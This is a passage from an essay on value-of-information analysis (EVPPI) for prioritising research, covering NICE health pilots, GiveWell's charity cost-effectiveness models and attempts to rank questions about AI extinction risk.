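- manual therapy for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease
- low-dose antibiotics for children with repeated urinary tract infections

The researchers built a model for each topic and sent the panels short reports on the value of research, including the value of learning particular inputs. Each topic took about six weeks of researcher time, spread over 10 to 12 weeks. All the analyses were ready in time for the programme's meetings, even though no topic met all the researchers' selection criteria.

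The pilot therefore showed that the method could be used in a real funding process. It is much weaker evidence that EVPPI leads to better funding decisions. In their conclusions, Claxton and colleagues discuss training for panel members, access to clinical experts and how to treat poor-quality data, but they do not rank the four topics or identify a funding decision that the analysis changed.

In a second pilot, this one for NICE, Claxton, Eggington and colleagues reanalyzed six topics, five of them with models from recent NICE assessments (*A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations*, 2005). They finished the core work within four weeks. The EVPI ranged from £2.8 million for liquid-based cytology, a method of cervical screening, to £865 million for the choice of drugs to prevent further vascular events in stroke patients. The stroke estimate was high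 enough to justify commissioning more research, but the cytology estimate was too low to make research a priority, although NICE's assessment had led to a recommendation for more research.

A difference of about 300-fold is useful to a funder even if both estimates are rough. Claxton and colleagues also valued groups of inputs separately, to see which comparisons a future study should include and which measurements it could leave out. But they did this after NICE had made its recommendations, so the pilot did not test whether funders would act on the results.

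They suggested two ways for NICE to adopt the method. Analysts could calculate the value of information during every assessment, or NICE could request the calculation later for selected research recommendations. The second option might need less work, but NICE could miss valuable research by selecting the wrong topics. The analysis is still optional two decades later.

### Horizon, population and delay

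The time horizon is hard to choose, because a new drug may replace the treatment in three years or doctors may still be using it in twenty. Research also takes time, and patients treated before the results arrive do not benefit from them. If a trial in the worked example takes four years, the value of a perfect answer falls from £86 million to £48 million over a ten-year horizon, and from £47 million to less than £9 million over a five-year horizon.

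This is a serious problem when a funder compares studies of different treatments, because an optimistic horizon can move a topic up the list. It matters less for studies of the same treatment. If they take equally long, changing the horizon scales their values by the same proportion, so their order stays the same. When their durations differ, a shorter horizon favours the faster study. With a ten-year horizon, a one-year costing study would still be worth up to £19 million, so the trial's advantage would shrink from four times to about two and a half times.

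The funder can also start from the price of the study and calculate how many patients' care it must inform to be worthwhile. If the EVPPI for a treatment's effect is £1,000 per patient, a £20 million trial of that treatment must inform the care of at least 20,000 patients, after discounting, to be worth its price. In the example, this would take just over two years after the results arrive, or somewhat longer once discounting includes the years of waiting. Judging whether a decision will last that long is often easier than choosing a time horizon.

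### Findings that do not change practice

EVPPI assumes that practice follows the evidence. In the worked example, if doctors learned that the treatment gains only 0.05 QALYs but stopped using it for only 60% of patients, the value of learning the effect would fall from £86 million to £52 million. The NHS normally has to fund a treatment within three months of a positive NICE recommendation, which helps patients get newly recommended treatments, but persuading doctors to give up a familiar treatment is a separate problem.

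Analysts usually respond by valuing implementation as well as research. In the example, a campaign that raised the figure from 60% to 100% would be worth up to £34 million, and the funder could compare it with other uses of the money. Claxton and colleagues called for a framework for making this comparison, since a health system may gain more from applying existing evidence than from collecting more.

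A study can also fail to answer its question. Lovell and colleagues worry that evidence collection for devices will run into the same problems as it did for medicines, where many companies did not comply with agreed data requests and some studies failed to address the key uncertainties. If a study has a 30% chance of producing nothing usable, its EVSI falls by 30%, but most of its cost remains.

### When the model itself is wrong

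A PSA covers uncertainty about a model's inputs, but the model may also have the wrong structure. For instance, it may wrongly assume that a treatment stops working when the trial ends. Claxton and colleagues warned that value of information estimates are particularly sensitive to such assumptions. NICE suggests testing alternative structures separately or, where possible, giving each a probability. Giving them probabilities turns the choice of structure into another uncertain input, with its own EVPPI.

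Strong and Oakley offer a more general method, in which the analyst divides the model into its component calculations and adds an uncertain error term to each one that might be wrong. The analyst gives these terms priors and includes them in the probabilistic sensitivity analysis, like any other input. Each term's EVPPI is an upper limit on the value of improving that part of the model.

Suppose the model in the worked example ignores what happens after the trial, and experts think the true gain is equally likely to be 0.05 QALYs higher or lower than the model's figure. At £20,000 per QALY, this error changes the expected net benefit of adopting the treatment from £500 to either £1,500 or −£500. If the health system knew the error, it could reject the treatment in the second case, which would raise the expected net benefit to £750. The EVPPI of the error is therefore £250 per patient, the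 same as that of the cost. A study that follows patients for longer could be worth as much as the costing study, although its value under the original model would be zero.

However, experts often have little evidence for setting priors on these errors. Error terms also do not help if the analyst has left out a relevant treatment. Claxton and colleagues found that leaving one out may not change which treatment NICE should recommend, but can still greatly change the value of research. A funder should therefore check the list of treatments before looking at the EVPPIs.

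### The cost of building a model

Six weeks of work costs little compared with a large trial, but a funder with a hundred proposals cannot spend six weeks on each. Researchers at SWOG, a US network that runs cancer trials, have also tried using value of information to prioritize studies. In settings like this, analysts need estimates before reviewers finish assessing the proposals.

Minimal models are one solution. If an earlier trial measured costs and QALYs directly over the whole period that matters, the analyst does not need to model the course of the disease. The trial already gives an estimate of the difference in net benefit between two treatments, with a mean m and a standard error s. If the uncertainty is roughly normal, then:

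EVPI = s × [φ(u) − u × Φ(−u)], where u = |m| / s

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at u, and Φ(−u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below −u. The calculation takes minutes, and for a mean of £500 and a standard error of £1,500 it gives an EVPI of about £381 per patient, or £33 million for the population in the worked example.

A minimal model of this kind does not separate the inputs, so it cannot show whether a trial or a costing study would be more valuable. It also does not work when the important effects appear long after the trial ends. A funder can use a minimal model to discard proposals whose EVPI is below their cost, then pay for full models and EVPPI analyses of the rest.

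## Attempts to rank charity and AI research with EVPPI

Health economists can calculate EVPPI because they start with a list of treatments, a cost-effectiveness threshold, and a model that converts health effects and costs into net benefit. Since 2022, a few analysts have tried to apply the calculation to charities and to the risks of AI. Analysts of charities come closer to having the inputs they need, because evaluators already estimate how much good each charity does per dollar.

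### Valuing the inputs of GiveWell's model

GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities to donors, publishes its cost-effectiveness models as spreadsheets. In 2022, a health economist at a pharmaceutical company rebuilt the main spreadsheet, counted at least 124 inputs, and estimated the value of learning some of them.

One example concerned Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A supplements to children. GiveWell multiplied the charity's estimated benefit by 66% to allow for problems such as treating a child twice or local partners inventing data. At 66%, another charity, Sightsavers, did more good per dollar. Helen Keller would overtake it only if the true multiplier was above 92%. The economist assumed that every value from 32% to 100% was equally likely, so the chance that the multiplier was above 92% was 8/68, or about 12%.

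If the multiplier is above 92%, it averages 96%, and Helen Keller produces 0.112 units of benefit per dollar, compared with 0.108 for Sightsavers. GiveWell was moving $65 million a year, so switching charities would gain roughly 0.2 million units a year. Sightsavers could supply those units at $9.20 each, so they are worth about $35 million over 40 years at a 4% discount rate. The answer has a 12% chance of changing the choice, so the EVPPI is about $4 million.

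GiveWell usually assumes a ten-year horizon when it values its own trials. Using that horizon instead of 40 years would cut the $4 million to about $1.7 million.

The economist then valued other inputs, using bell-shaped priors for some of them, and left out those that no trial could settle. These came top:

| Input | EVPPI | Divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| How well old vitamin A trials apply where Helen Keller works now | $10 million | $1 million |
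| How quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer | $9 million | $0.9 million |
| Whether the results of a key deworming trial would replicate | $5 million | $0.5 million |
| Sightsavers' benefits that the model covers only by a rough guess | $5 million | $0.5 million |
| Sightsavers' own multiplier for problems at the charity | $3 million | $0.3 million |

A bell-shaped prior makes values above 92% rarer, which was enough to remove Helen Keller's multiplier, a $4 million item, from a table that ends at $3 million. The economist had set the ranges by gut feeling, at 5%, 20% or 50% either side of GiveWell's figure, and warned GiveWell to replace them before acting on the results.

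The last column corrects for how GiveWell spends its money. The original figures assume that it gives everything to the best charity and would move everything if a different charity turned out to be best. GiveWell actually splits its funds among several charities, so the economist divided each figure by ten. The order stays the same, but fewer studies are worth paying for. A systematic review of the literature, which the economist priced at about $500,000, costs less than all five original ceilings but clearly less than only two of the reduced ones. Using the same divisor for every figure is also crude, because the value of extra income affects several charities while the deworming trial affects only deworming grants. Adjusting each figure for the share of funding it actually affects could change the order.

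### Valuing whole charities

Also in 2022, Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao put probability distributions on GiveWell's models of five charities and asked what share of its budget GiveWell could sensibly spend on learning their true cost-effectiveness. Let U be the benefit per dollar of the charity that looks best today, and I the average benefit per dollar if GiveWell could choose after learning the truth. Spending a share c of the budget on research leaves 1 − c for grants, so research breaks even when (1 − c) × I = U. The ceiling is therefore:

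c = 1 − U/I

With U at 0.0611 and I at about 0.0688, this is a little over 11%. Nolan and colleagues report 11.3%. They also calculated a separate ceiling for each charity.

| Charity | Expected benefit per dollar | 95% interval | Ceiling, as share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Keller International | 0.0611 | 0.0465 to 0.0819 | 0.75% |
| New Incentives | 0.0521 | 0.0139 to 0.117 | 10.3% |
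| Against Malaria Foundation | 0.0384 | 0.0234 to 0.0616 | 0.4% |
| Malaria Consortium | 0.0318 | 0.0196 to 0.0452 | 0% |
| GiveDirectly | 0.0036 | 0.0017 to 0.0068 | 0% |

Nearly all the value comes from studying New Incentives, which pays caregivers in Nigeria to have children vaccinated. It is a close second to Helen Keller and has by far the widest interval, so it would often rank first after a perfect study. GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, would have to be about 17 times better than expected to change the choice.

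For each of these ceilings, Nolan and colleagues fixed the other four charities at their expected values. This is exact if the charities' values are independent, because a funder who learns only about New Incentives must still judge the others by their averages. But charities share some inputs, such as the value of saving a life relative to raising incomes. If the values of New Incentives and Helen Keller tend to rise and fall together, the gap between them varies less and the 10.3% is probably too high.

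They also altered distributions that had very long tails or a large chance of negative values, assuming they had made a mistake. They call this an "aesthetic bias". It matters because EVPPI comes from the cases in which a charity that looks second-best turns out to be the best, and many of those cases are in the upper tail. The normal formula for minimal models shows how sensitive the answer is to the width of the interval. It gives a ceiling of just under 10% for New Incentives' interval, about 3% for one half as wide, and about 16% for one 50% wider.

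Nolan and colleagues studied the Catherine Hamlin Fistula Foundation, which treats and helps prevent a childbirth injury. A three-day analysis put its expected benefit at 0.057 per dollar, and the value of learning its true benefit at no more than 17% of GiveWell's budget. They then ranked the analysis's inputs by the value of learning each one, holding all the others at their means, a shortcut that can fail when a model is nonlinear. The two inputs most worth learning were the number of midwives trained each year and the share of a midwife's career spent outside the foundation.

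Their other results suggest how large the error might be. They gave every input the same mean as GiveWell's figure, yet the expected benefit came out 12.8% above GiveWell's estimate for Helen Keller and 13.8% above it for New Incentives. The fistula foundation is only about 7% behind Helen Keller. A similar error in that comparison could put the wrong charity ahead and change every input's EVPPI, so the midwife ranking needs a proper inner average before anyone relies on it.

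Nolan and colleagues suggest spending about a tenth of the ceiling, a rule they take from the consultant Douglas Hubbard. No fixed fraction is right in every case. In the worked example of a new treatment, EVSI ranged from zero to 88% of EVPPI, depending on the accuracy of the trial.

### What GiveWell and Coefficient Giving calculate now

According to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 26*, it made 18 grants in 2025, worth about $39 million, for research that could improve its later grants. GiveWell estimates the value of each proposed study separately instead of ranking inputs by EVPPI.

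In *How does research affect philanthropy?*, GiveWell's Dan Brown illustrates the method with a $2 million study that has a 30% chance of persuading GiveWell to move $10 million a year, for ten years, from programs 10 times as cost-effective as cash transfers to one 11 times as cost-effective. The expected gain is 0.3 × $10 million × (11 − 10), which is equivalent to $3 million a year in cash transfers, or about $24 million in total after discounting. That is 12 times the cost of the study, compared with 10 times for an ordinary grant, so the study is the better use of $2 million.

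GiveWell's method is closer to EVSI than to EVPPI, because it starts from the chance that a particular study changes a decision. It also handles the budget problem better than dividing by ten, since GiveWell estimates how much money each result would move. In its model of an eyeglasses trial, GiveWell valued its own $3.8 million contribution at about 13 times cash. About 70% of that value came from the chance that a poor result would lead it to spend less on eyeglasses. GiveWell's *How Do You Value Information?* makes the more general point that disappointing findings are useful because the money can go elsewhere.

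Most of the numbers behind these rankings are guesses, which makes the rankings less reliable. For the eyeglasses program, GiveWell estimated how much funding three regions could absorb, then divided the estimate by four "to be conservative". *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder* (Brown, Salisbury and Ball, 2025) describes the framework as one input among others in deciding which research to fund.

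The evidence that research changes where money goes is better here than in the British health pilots. Brown reports that a $4 million trial of New Incentives found an effect 1.7 times GiveWell's earlier estimate and led to more than $100 million in grants. GiveWell also put $250,000 into a trial of a seasonal migration program. Without the trial's poor results, it would likely have spent $5 million a year on the program. GiveWell chose these examples, so they do not show how often its studies prove worthwhile.

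Ranking every input by EVPPI would require a probabilistic sensitivity analysis of each model. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* proposes only low and high values for key inputs, and simple simulations in some cases. GiveWell intends to keep its "best guess" models.

Nobody appears to have published an EVPPI for a choice between whole causes, such as global health and AI safety. Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, converts health and income into a common unit and funds grants whose estimated value meets a minimum, or bar. In 2026, it lowered the bar for its global health and wellbeing grants from about 2,000 to about 1,000. Like a change in NICE's threshold, this alters the value of research. A program estimated at 1,500 is now above the bar, so a study of it is useful if it might lower the estimate below 1,000,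 rather than raise it above 2,000 as before.

We can roughly compare causes by assuming that a funder gives to each in proportion to its estimated effectiveness. If the estimates are accurate, the good done is proportional to the square of effectiveness. The average of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, so the value of knowing a cause's effectiveness perfectly is proportional to the variance. A cause that looks mediocre but is very uncertain may therefore deserve study before a better one that the funder understands well. This comparison assumes that spending can grow with the estimates and that the funder can measure very different causes in the same unit.

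### Ranking questions about AI by how far they move beliefs

Work on AI risk usually starts from a forecast instead of a choice between grants. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute report, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for questions whose answers would most change a forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100, defining extinction as a world population below 5,000. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts, and used the interviews to write 75 questions about possible events. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and how their extinction forecast would change if it did or did not happen.

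Let U be extinction and c the event in the question. The value of the question is:

VOI(c) = P(c) × D[P(U|c), P(U)] + P(not c) × D[P(U|not c), P(U)]

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a new probability q and an old probability p, it equals q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]. The study then divides VOI by the value of learning U itself, which is the highest VOI possible. The result is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average.

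Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 1%. If an event with a 10% probability would raise that forecast to 5.5%, and its absence would lower it to 0.5%, learning whether it happens would remove about 11% of the uncertainty. The best question in the study, about an AI causing many deaths followed by an ineffective response, would remove 6.3% on average. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites would remove 0.28% on average. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For later dates, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

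These ratios are rough because they come from eight forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute also notes that participants had to make difficult conditional forecasts very quickly. Given the ninefold gap, popularity is still likely a poor guide to which questions are informative.

This measure is a form of EVPPI for an estimation problem. The "decision" is which probability to report, and the payoff is the logarithmic score, which rewards a forecaster for putting a high probability on what happens. Jackson and colleagues applied the squared-error version, in which EVPPI is the expected fall in variance, to estimates of HIV prevalence in London. The result depends on which loss is used. In the example above, the answer removes 11% of the uncertainty under the logarithmic score, but only about 2% of the variance. Jackson and colleagues suggest asking decision-makers what they would pay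 for a given fall in variance, which would express the value of an estimate in money.

A question whose answer would change a forecast may still have no value for a decision. Suppose a government puts the risk of extinction at 1%, and would raise that to 5.5% if an event with a 10% probability happens and lower it to 0.5% if it doesn't. A precaution would cost the world $10 trillion and halve the risk, and the government values the loss at $1,000 trillion, or about $125,000 for each person alive. At a risk of 1%, the precaution is worth $5 trillion, so the government should not take it. At 5.5%, it is worth $27.5 trillion, a net gain of $17.5 trillion. The EVPPI of learning whether the event will happen is 10% of that gain, or $1.75 trillion, provided the answer arrives in time to act. If the government counts future generations and values the loss ten times as highly, the precaution is worth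 taking at all three risks, so the EVPPI is zero even though the answer changes the forecast by the same amount.

The forecasts also combine the effect of an event with the effect of people's reaction to it. In the study, experts thought extinction more likely if AI systems first deprived many people of basic rights or services. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in another of its projects, participants who were worried about AI thought extinction would be less likely after warning incidents that killed many people, mostly because they expected society to respond. An EVPPI calculation has to keep that response separate, since it is the decision that the information is supposed to improve. Funders also cannot get the answers to most of these questions by funding research and can only watch for them, so the list is a better guide to what to monitor than to which studies to commission.

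### EVPPI in a risk model built by language models

*Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling* (Marx, 2026) applied the EVPPI formula directly to find the events for which new research or AI evaluations would most change the choice of intervention. A language model extracted chains of events leading from sources of risk to harm from a policy report. Other models merged events that appeared in several chains under different names, combining the chains into a single network. A language model, used in place of experts, then gave low, middle and high estimates of each event's probability and estimated the harm in dollars. Marx turned these estimates into priors and ran nested Monte Carlo.

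The formula is the usual one for EVPPI, with the lowest expected harm in place of the highest expected net benefit. The result depends on which interventions are available and what each one does, but the methods section does not list them, so a high EVPPI is hard to interpret.

Marx tested the step that merges events, using 50 pairs that should merge and 50 that should not. The model merged 74% of the pairs it should have and 16% of those it should not have. The test checks the structure of the network, with mediocre results, but not whether the probabilities are accurate or the EVPPI ranking is right. Marx presents the work as a proof of concept and advises against basing decisions on it. Its most useful contribution is speed, since experts could start by correcting a draft network before they spend weeks building a model.

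### Finding out which world we are in

The economist who valued GiveWell's inputs also wrote an essay on AI risk in 2022. It used a six-step argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which every step must occur for AI to cause a catastrophe. The economist surveyed 42 readers of online forums, then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which drew one answer at random for each step and multiplied the six together. About half of the results were below 3%, and around 5% were above 50%. Because the answers are multiplied, one low answer makes the result small regardless of the others.

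The essay's headline risk figure was 1.6%, a geometric average, but a risk-neutral funder choosing today needs the simple average, around 15%. The spread matters when deciding whether to investigate further. For example, a protective program might cost $1 trillion and be worth its cost only if the risk is above 3%. A funder using the simple average would build it, and half the time would waste some or all of the money. Learning the true risk would then be worth up to $500 billion. The essay suggests first investigating whether people could contain a power-seeking AI, because the answers best distinguished safe worlds from dangerous ones.

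This is a good argument for research, but the calculation is incomplete. The essay doesn't list programs with their costs and effects, so the $500 billion is only an illustration. It also treats disagreement between people as uncertainty that research could remove. Finally, it draws each step independently, although someone pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others. That correlation would make both very low and very high risks more common.

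### Guessed priors and moral inputs

Health economists can often base priors on trials, but analysts of AI have to rely on judgement. Forecasters, including superforecasters, have often underestimated AI progress. This is a reason for caution about the conditional-trees study's comparison with popular questions, which rests on eight superforecasters, although their record concerns progress rather than extinction. Four to six experts also rated each of some of the questions. McCaslin and colleagues found weak evidence that the experts valued different questions than the superforecasters did, giving more weight to whether researchers succeed in making AI systems safe. A ranking from one group alone may therefore reflect that group's priors more than the questions themselves.

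Moral inputs cause a different problem: an analyst can give them a prior and compute an EVPPI, but no study could reveal their true values. In the 2022 analysis of GiveWell's model, the inputs that most affected the choice of charity included two such inputs, the discount rate and the value of a year of life relative to higher income. Studies can still inform these values. Brown describes a survey that asked people like those GiveWell's programs serve how they valued preventing a death compared with doubling a person's income for a year. For a child under five, the survey's two methods gave ratios of 143 and 318, and GiveWell raised its own figure from 47 to 100 in response.

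Even the conversion between two funders' units can matter more than a field study. GiveWell's recommendations looked 44% better after Coefficient Giving revised how it compares its units with GiveWell's. Calculating EVPPI separately under each moral view or conversion is more informative than averaging over them, because it shows a funder which research is valuable under all of them.

Defenders of these methods reply that funders have to choose research anyway, and that a rough ranking with visible guesses is better than an unexamined one. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, by a co-author of Nolan and colleagues, argues for putting a distribution on every input. The reply is most convincing when a result survives large changes in the guesses. *Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly* estimates that learning GiveDirectly's cost-effectiveness would be worthwhile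 only if the decision involved 7 trillion times as much money as the research cost. No reasonable change to the priors would make that study worthwhile. Similarly, both experts and superforecasters found questions about concrete harms from AI informative, despite their very different forecasts. But inputs worth $5 million and $3 million under gut-feeling priors could easily swap ranks if those priors changed.
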